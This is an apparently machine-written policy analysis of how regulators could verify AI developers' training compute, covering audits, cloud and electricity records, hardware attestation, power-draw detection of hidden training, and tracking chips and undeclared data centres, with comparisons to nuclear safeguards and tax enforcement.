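The last row uses the nuclear accounting rule that inspectors can reliably detect a loss of about 3.3 standard errors. On any of these readings, the audit should expose a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but could miss one of 10²⁵. With a million accelerators, however, 6 percent of all compute would be enough for 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the audit could also miss a run of 10²⁶.

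Such an error matters less for Dean and Larsen's purpose. In one of their examples, a company reduces the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. If the true figure were 26 percent, the company would be using nearly a third more compute for capabilities than it reported, but it would still have made most of the promised cut. A system could therefore verify a broad slowdown even if it were too inaccurate to enforce a threshold for individual runs.

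### Checking the account against other records

Regulators need checks on individual runs to enforce the EU's threshold. A developer can make its own two FLOP estimates agree, so Erben and colleagues would also compare them with other evidence. This comparison is much stronger when some of the records come from outside the company.

One way for the regulator to check the developer's reported accelerator-hours is to estimate them from the electricity used during training. Suppose each working accelerator uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A run of 10.4 million accelerator-hours would then use about 14.6 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported only 6.5 million hours, that would account for only 9.1 gigawatt-hours, and the difference would be hard to explain. But if the developer reported the true hours and understated its utilisation, the electricity used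 would match its declaration, and this check would not reveal the understatement.

The developer supplies the energy figure in the AI Act's technical documentation, so the figure is an independent check on the developer's compute account only if the regulator can trace it to a utility's meter that covers only the chips used for the training run.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues would use these records to estimate the type and size of a customer's work. A customer that had tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for several weeks probably carried out a large training run. Applying the hardware formula to these records gives an upper limit on the run's size. Data on traffic between the chips would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an upper limit.

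A developer could try to defeat this check by splitting a run among several cloud companies, much as the Philippine importers split their shipments. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detecting workloads that have been split or modified to avoid regulation, based on what cloud providers could realistically observe. Someone would have to combine the providers' records, since each would see only its own part of the run.

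Requiring cloud companies to report would also be legally difficult for the EU. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the requirement would need either the cooperation of other governments or a law that reaches beyond the EU. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have a reason to do this, and a refusal could help the regulator decide whom to examine more closely.

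The finished model provides another check. Research on *scaling laws* has found that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and compute, so the regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its test results. It could investigate if a model declared at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP performed like others trained with ten times as much. An honest developer could get the same result through distillation or better training methods, so a surprising score would justify questions but not a penalty.

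### The Danish tax experiment

Taxation offers better evidence on how much outside records matter. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen et al., 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the others. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees among these taxpayers, warning that it might or would audit their next return.

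Danish employers, banks and other institutions report most personal income directly to the tax authority. The audits found that taxpayers had understated this income by well under 1 percent, but had understated the income that only they reported, such as self-employment earnings, by roughly 40 percent. Both the earlier audits and the letters made people declare more of this self-reported income the next year, but had no clear effect on income that a third party had reported.

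The experiment randomised the audits and letters but not the kind of income people earned, so some of the gap between the two rates may reflect differences between the people who earn each kind. Auditors may also have missed some evasion. Even so, the gap is so large that a compute regulator should probably try to obtain independent records before it hires more people to examine the developer's own.

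Employers' reports are useful partly because an employer and its workers would find it hard to collude in falsifying them. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argued that a large firm with accurate business records cannot easily sustain such collusion, because any one of its many employees could reveal it. A cloud company that rents chips to an unrelated developer is in a similar position, because it needs accurate records to bill the developer and would take a legal risk by falsifying them.

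The comparison is much weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same firm, as at Google, which trains its models in its own data centres. Google's records of its own usage are closer to a self-employed person's tax return than to an employer's report. Erben and colleagues accept that cloud data may be less valuable in such cases. Anthropic is an intermediate case, because Amazon and Google both supply computing to it and have invested in it. They have a financial interest in its success but remain separate companies with their own accounts and legal duties.

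Even if a firm owns its data centres, its chip suppliers know what they delivered, its utility knows how much power it sold, and its customers know what they paid for. An auditor can use customers' payments to test whether chips were really serving them. One record in the example covers 21,600 accelerator-hours. At 20 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP to process a token, so the chips should have processed around 16 billion tokens. If customers' bills accounted for only 2 billion, the auditor would want to know what else the chips were used for.

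This test is rough, since inference efficiency varies and some customers use free services. It would catch a developer that claimed thousands of chips were serving nonexistent customers, but probably not one that overstated a real service's compute by 10 percent.

Large firms also have many employees who may notice a false account. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud companies. But only a few people may know how a developer classified a particular job, which would make compute fraud easier to hide than payroll fraud.

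### Who should do the audit

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this arrangement reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

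AI regulators could copy all three changes, but they would have far fewer auditors to choose from. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators of AI models often have limited resources and little information about how companies develop their models. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Experts also move between industry and government. One contributor to that report now works at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but a regulator would need rules on how soon an auditor could take a job with a company it had audited.

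*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a policy that would leave too much to auditors' judgement. A company would have to convince third-party auditors that a model was safe before deploying it. Because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument of that kind for a dangerously capable model, Westover expects commercial pressure to turn the audit into a formality. Counting accelerator-hours requires much less judgement, though auditors would still need some to decide what the hours were used for.

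In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI labs, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. If the law gave these evaluators access to job logs and data centres, they could also audit compute. They could examine a suspicious job while it was still running and question the staff responsible the same day, whereas a quarterly auditor would have only the records.

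Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may also come to see things as the company does. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally let its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear power plant for at most seven years. An AI regulator would probably need to rotate its evaluators more often, because it would oversee so few companies, and have someone outside the lab select records.

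### Trade secrets and disputed categories

A useful log reveals a lot about a developer's methods, including its code, datasets and failed experiments. Publishing only percentages protects most of this from competitors, but the auditor still has to see some of the underlying records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses the problem by separating the collection of evidence from its evaluation. The developer commits to the records as the work proceeds, and the evaluation happens later on computers disconnected from outside networks. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described technical methods for confidential audits that would not require developers to share their models with the auditors.

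These methods limit what an auditor can take away, but someone still has to understand the work. An auditor who sees only that a job ran unchanged code on unchanged data can't tell whether the code trained a model. Someone has to read enough of the code to decide, and developers may reasonably object if that person later joins a rival.

The dispute over categories would remain even with full access. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are unclear, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capabilities with compute that isn't counted as capabilities research. That condition is hard to meet, because a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and much more useful.

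A rule about which models a company may use would avoid some of these arguments. Evan Hubinger has advocated blocking the internal deployment of new models rather than reallocating compute. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, respond that caps on research compute are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed. Lifland also points out that an auditor enforcing a delay would still need a full compute account to check that none of the company's internal jobs was running a restricted model.

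For a compute threshold, the auditor only has to determine whether a job contributed to a particular model's training. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would help, because an auditor could start from the finished model and trace the data and earlier training that went into it. But a developer that wanted to hide part of the run would try to break those links, and it controls the software that records them.

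## Hardware attestation and independent measurement

Inspectors could use two kinds of evidence that the developer has less control over than its own job log. The chips could sign records that the developer can't alter, or the inspectorate could attach its own instruments to the power supply. Researchers made progress on both in 2026, but mostly with single chips, small models or simulations.

### How a chip signs a statement

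An *attestation* is a signed technical statement, usually from hardware, of what a machine is or has run. The manufacturer places a private digital key inside the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

Suppose an inspectorate wants to know whether a chip runs approved logging firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

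1. When the chip starts, built-in circuits compute a hash of the firmware before running it. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The inspectorate sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and its log entries with the private key.
4. The inspectorate checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved firmware.

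If the developer had changed one line of the firmware, the measurement would be different. The random number prevents the developer from resending last month's answer.

A valid attestation shows that a chip with a particular key started particular software. If that software counts operations correctly, the signed count is good evidence of how much work the chip did. The developer in the earlier example could then no longer claim 25 percent utilisation when the true figure was 40 percent.

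The attestation does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws, and it can show that a job was inference only if the firmware can recognise inference. It also gives the inspectorate no information about chips that never report.

The inspectorate has to trust the manufacturer, which installed the keys, and whoever approved the firmware. This is a serious problem between rival states, because a government may suspect that a foreign chipmaker has helped its home country. The operator also has the chip in its building, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that hardware security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation.

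### Shavit's design

Shavit's answer was to combine attestation with physical inspection, in a design that researchers still use as a starting point. The design relies on a model's weights, or parameters, changing at every step of training, so a copy of them is a kind of fingerprint of the training that came before.

The firmware briefly freezes a chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it. The developer also has to keep a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order, and versions of the model from different stages.

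The inspectorate later chooses chips at random. An inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering, which would be nearly impossible to hide after most physical attacks. The developer must then produce a transcript that leads to the copied weights. To test the transcript, the inspectorate re-runs a few segments and compares the results. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much compute the run used.

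Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectorate would have to examine to have a 90 percent chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. The figures below are for a developer with 100,000 chips about as fast as those in the 90-day example.

| Size of run | Chips needed if the run lasts a year | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 4,000 | 60 |

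Strictly speaking, the inspectorate could rely on these numbers only for runs that reached twice the legal limit. A copy made before a prohibited run passes the limit looks the same as one from a legal run, so only copies made after that point are evidence of a violation.

Shavit also estimated that a worldwide inspectorate overseeing 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

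The design leaves several problems unsolved. Nobody had a proven method for rejecting every false transcript. The firmware would need to find the weights in the chip's memory, but different programs store them in different places. Shavit also saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from unrelated work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored.

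### Sealed chips and how ready they are

Shavit's inspectors would find tampering after the event. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware that would react to it immediately. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the private key, and the chip could no longer sign anything. The owner or a regulator could also set the circuit to disable the chip permanently.

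Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records to certify that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large run that lacks a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues propose making the whole design open source so that rival governments could examine it, and having the supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction.

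In April 2025, some AI chips already had the basic security features for this system. They could encrypt their work and provide some verification, but not for jobs that used several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support those jobs too. Software for an inspectorate is further behind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that attested monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's sensors do not yet exist.

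The sealed enclosure will probably take longest. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that custom chips good enough for verification would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. They are arguing for a rival method, which gives them some incentive to be pessimistic about custom chips. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected security compromises in early ones. Even a perfect design would not cover the chips that companies have already bought.

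### Re-running the training or proving it

Even with a signed record of a chip's memory, the inspectorate must test the developer's account of how the model stored there was produced. It can repeat some of the work itself or require a mathematical proof that the developer did the work as stated.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach on small networks. As in the cloud system Jin and colleagues described, the person training the model commits to hashes during training, and a random draw then selects segments to check. The verifier repeats these segments and compares the results with the originals. The chance of catching fabricated segments follows the same formula as in random checks of a developer's records.

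The two results almost never match exactly, because chips round as they add numbers and the order of the additions can change between runs. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to accept honest runs but strict enough to catch forged ones. SciCheck rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Nguyen and colleagues note that other researchers had fooled an earlier re-running method with false logs that took less computation to produce than honest training.

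Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the network again. Most of that went to a complete reference run by the verifier, which no regulator could afford for a large model. Re-running the selected segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and accounted for most of the accuracy. However, the verifier set the tolerance from the reference run, so a regulator that skipped the run would need another way to set it. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 800,000 times as many.

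Re-running also exposes the developer's data and weights. Shavit would do it on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do without chips that both sides trust. Taps on the network would record the traffic between chips, and separate sets of hardware would repeat the sampled work and check each other's results. Small, simple devices would do the security-critical jobs, such as computing hashes and controlling what information leaves.

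A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing the inputs, so the developer could keep everything secret. Until recently such proofs seemed too expensive. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that most of this cost is avoidable because the proof need not repeat the training. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, starting weights and model design before the run. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a network tap records hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it on its own chips and produces a proof that randomly selected numbers in it are correct and match the hashes. If 1 percent of the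 numbers were wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP, which would let a developer commit to a compute limit in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B on a $100 million budget. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips perform every operation in a fixed order, because results in this scheme must match to the last digit.

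| | Re-running segments | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.5 to 2.3 times a retraining in SciCheck, mostly for the reference run | An estimated 2–10% on top of training |
| Who sees the data and weights | The verifier, or a closed facility | Only the developer |
| Numerical differences | Allowed up to a set tolerance | None allowed |
| Training covered | Tested on networks of up to 500,000 parameters | Designed for the basic training of dense models, not yet built |

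The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs is much less certain than the measured results for re-running. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and put a working proof of concept about 36 months away. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a model with even a million parameters, and they accept that failing to do so would force them to redesign the system. The system also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts architectures, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, which are common in the most advanced models.

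Both methods test only training that the developer has declared. A flawless proof for one run does not show whether other chips in the building, which the developer has listed under inference, are being used for training.

### Telling training from inference

To check those chips, researchers have looked for physical signs of training. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and weight updates. These steps change how a chip uses power and memory, and a computer program can learn to recognise the pattern.

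In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the recordings of other work as training. The readings reveal nothing about the data or the model's weights, so developers have less reason to object to them.

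The method's weakness is that the operator's software reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones, and that no improvement to the program would prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge the problem and say their method needs a protected path for the readings, signatures on them, and attestation of the monitoring software.

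Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own sensors. From 930 five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The operator can't forge these readings without interfering with the probe, but the inspectorate needs physical access to the hardware and probably has to guard the probe continuously.

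Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200, but the program learned to recognize the operator's declared work rather than training, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours with a small language model, and the program found all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

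One meter for a whole building would be much simpler to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their combined power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated this signal along with the power use of inference and smaller jobs. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from a five-minute recording, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

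These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The model of training power came from published measurements, but the team built its own model of inference power and didn't check it against a real data centre. Other machinery or software with a similar rhythm could also set off an alarm.

All four studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Concealment sometimes worked, but it often slowed the training. Rahman and Tajdari's program detected 43 percent of the training under the most difficult of 20 kinds of disguise when it had no earlier examples of that kind. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that normally takes three days would take between four and ten. Kimpson's program detected at least 99.9 percent of the disguised training on a single chip, but the study did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

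In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. In separate tests on a model with 30 million parameters, it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, and a less effective variant needed 267 percent more. Nobody knows whether large models would need a similar proportion of extra compute. If they did, a hidden 10²⁵ run in the 90-day example would fill about 6.2 percent of the accelerator-hours instead of 3.2 percent. A disguise that hid the run from the meter would therefore make the false records easier to find, because inspectors checking records at random would need about 47 checks instead of 92.

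Working out how much computation took place is harder. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so an electricity meter gives only a loose limit on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips in their study of covert compute. In the worst case, total power use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

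The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the inspectorate could re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at peak speed, so up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations could remain hidden if the same limit applied. That is enough for a run well over the EU threshold, but not for one of 10²⁶ operations.

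Detecting training is also less useful where training is allowed. AI companies train models all the time, and a power meter doesn't show which model a job belongs to. The method is most useful for chips that the developer says are serving customers or standing idle, because any training on them would contradict the declaration.

### Thousands of alarms an hour

Kimpson's program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe and the same rate held, an inspectorate would receive about 11,000 alarms an hour, even if the developer was honest. Each of the 36 people in the EU's enforcement unit would have to handle more than 300 alarms an hour, day and night.

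The true alarm rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came while it was idle. It ran inference for less than half an hour without an alarm, so Kimpson could conclude only that the rate during inference was probably below 6.3 alarms an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 chips running inference would produce 630,000 alarms an hour.

An inspectorate could raise the threshold so that only very unusual readings cause an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's program gives a probability that a chip is training, so the user can choose the threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers. But the threshold would have to be extremely high to solve the problem, because 100,000 chips would produce one false alarm a day between them even if each chip caused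 one only about every 270 years. As with missing plutonium, raising the threshold also means that more real violations go undetected.

Pooling the signals works better because a large run affects many chips for a long time. Suppose all 100,000 chips should be serving customers and Rahman and Tajdari's error rates hold.

| | Honest developer | Developer using 3,200 chips for hidden training |
|---|---|---|
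| Chips wrongly flagged | 3,060 | About 2,960 |
| Chips correctly flagged | 0 | About 3,160 |
| Total flagged | 3,060 | About 6,130 |

Even in the dishonest case, nearly half of the flagged chips are false alarms, so one flagged chip is weak evidence. But the total is twice what it would be in the honest case. If the errors on different chips were independent, chance would rarely move the honest total by more than about 100. The inspectorate could ignore individual alarms and investigate only when the total rose.

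Signals can also be pooled over time. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute recording would mean almost three false alarms per building per day. In their simulations of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues instead combined all of a day's recordings into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, or one false alarm in nearly three years. This test still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used the best disguises. Waiting a day is a disadvantage, though, because 100,000 chips could complete a third of a 10²⁵ run in that time.

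Pooling reduces random errors but not errors that the chips share, just as weighing more batches of plutonium does not correct a miscalibrated scale. If the developer changed its software for serving customers, false alarms might double on all 100,000 chips at once. The total would be the same as if 3,200 chips were training in secret. To tell the two cases apart, the inspectorate would need an up-to-date record of what honest work looks like on those chips.

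### When the baseline is false

Kimpson's method depends on such a record. The inspectorate first records a chip's current while the operator runs only declared work. Some of these baseline recordings are used to train the program to recognise normal current, and others to set the alarm threshold. The operator controls the chip throughout, so Kimpson tested what would happen if the baseline was wrong.

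Some mistakes were obvious. When the recordings left out all idle time, the program signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice this immediately and correct the baseline.

A falsified baseline was much more dangerous. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The program then failed to detect any of the training in one hidden run, although it had previously detected all of it. It also raised fewer alarms than before on declared work, so it would have seemed to the inspectorate to be working better.

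An honest mistake could have the same effect. The program missed all 188 hidden periods of training when idle time was included in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to teach it what was normal. It also raised no alarms on declared work.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running training on the chip themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the honest mistake, because the monitor then flagged only 0.17 percent of known training. But it would not have exposed the falsified threshold, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training and missed only the hidden run, which looked more like inference. The test has to resemble whatever the operator might hide, and the inspectorate may not know what that is.

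Kimpson likens the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare an object with a reference warhead and must first establish that the reference is genuine. A state's initial report has a similar role in nuclear safeguards. A baseline recording is in effect another first declaration, and if it is false, accurate measurements afterwards may only confirm it.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train a model during them. To do this, inspectors need to know what the chip is computing, which is what the monitor was meant to detect. They could solve this problem by loading and running the declared software themselves, or by making the recordings on their own chips, if the patterns proved similar enough to those from the developer's chips.

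One recording session would not be enough to establish a baseline. In a small test, a baseline recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Kimpson's recordings of declared work all came from one small model, whereas a large developer serves many models to millions of people and changes them often. Each new kind of work would need its own recording, and each recording would give the developer another chance to falsify the baseline.

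## Searching for undeclared data centres and training runs

Meters and signed logs work only on chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA had a similar limitation in Iraq before 1991. Its inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its declared reactors, and the fuel was all there. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a weapon. Iraq was also building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya that it had not declared.

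After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear work and gave the IAEA far wider access. Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment programme. In June 1991, U.S. intelligence directed inspectors to a military site near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. But intelligence agencies had also missed most of it before the war. The U.S.-led coalition began the war with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors eventually found more than 20.

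### The Additional Protocol

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model *Additional Protocol*, which a state accepts on top of its safeguards agreement. The state must declare not only nuclear material but also research on enrichment, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings near its reactors at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have tried to disprove a false description.

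Nuclear inspectors can visit declared places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which may still contain uranium years after work with it ended. At places the state has not declared, they may take only environmental samples, and a state that cannot grant access may offer a neighbouring location instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections give inspectors broader powers on paper.

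The protocol is voluntary. It is in force in at least 138 states by the EU's count, or roughly three-quarters of those with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Iran applied it provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it.

### Iran

In February 2019, IAEA inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, which Israel had publicly named as a secret nuclear store. The containers inside were gone by then, but the samples contained particles of processed uranium. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes the IAEA's director general as saying in 2021 that questions about four undeclared locations remained unresolved after about two years. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The samples exposed a gap in Iran's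 declarations, but six years later inspectors still could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in the country.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in nine days later, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency then lost track of material that Iran had declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, about ten significant quantities, when the attacks began. By June 2026, the agency could not say how much remained or where it was. It also did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

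Access improved for a while. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran ended the arrangement for these visits on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution requesting regular reports on its uranium stocks. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, a year and a half after the first strikes, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

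Training a model leaves no such particles, so inspectors searching for undeclared computing would have to find the chips, the building or someone who knew about them.

### Hidden sites and hidden uses

Iraq hid some of its work at a declared site and some at places it had never declared. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish undeclared use of known chips, which an account of the chips' compute can expose, from an undeclared cluster. The cluster could be in a locked room at a declared data centre or in a warehouse in another country.

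A hidden room in a declared data centre is an easier problem than a separate, undeclared site, which inspectors can't find without a lead. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design and visiting during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room. Inspectors could also compare the electricity entering the building with what the declared equipment should use.

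### Following chips from the factory

The most reliable leads are likely to come from the few companies that make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today. A regulator could therefore register new chips at a handful of plants, before buyers spread them over thousands of buildings.

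For chips already sold, the makers' sales records could serve as a second list to check declarations against, like a ship's stow plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, recommends collecting several years of these records. It argues that even classified government projects have probably bought their chips through channels investigators could trace.

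Baker and colleagues would then have inspectors verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a developer bought a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors asked to see 300 chips drawn at random from the maker's list, they would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 10,000. They would need to see the chips quickly, or the developer could bring the missing ones back for the visit.

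Existing stocks of chips weaken this method. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these, and each was as fast as Nvidia's H100, the owner could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about seven hours. A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster and doesn't show that one exists, but the limit is far too high to rule out a prohibited run.

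Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency that relied largely on NBC's reporting. If a chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, that sum would buy 50,000 chips. A single developer with all of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

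Customs authorities and banks hold other useful records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for a surge of chip imports into a region with too few declared data centres to use them, and having banks flag large hardware purchases. A buyer could evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or chips made locally.

### Asking a chip where it is

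A registry records where a chip should be. A server at a known place could check this remotely by requesting a signed reply from the chip, as in attestation, and timing how long it takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network could have delayed it.

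Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and respond from there while the real chip was abroad. A chip that never responds may be smuggled, broken or switched off. Even a genuine response gives only a general location, so it would not show whether the chip was in a declared data centre or a secret one nearby.

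In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips to prevent smuggling. The industry's trade association called the technology "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia had privately told him it could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, Congress was considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence act.

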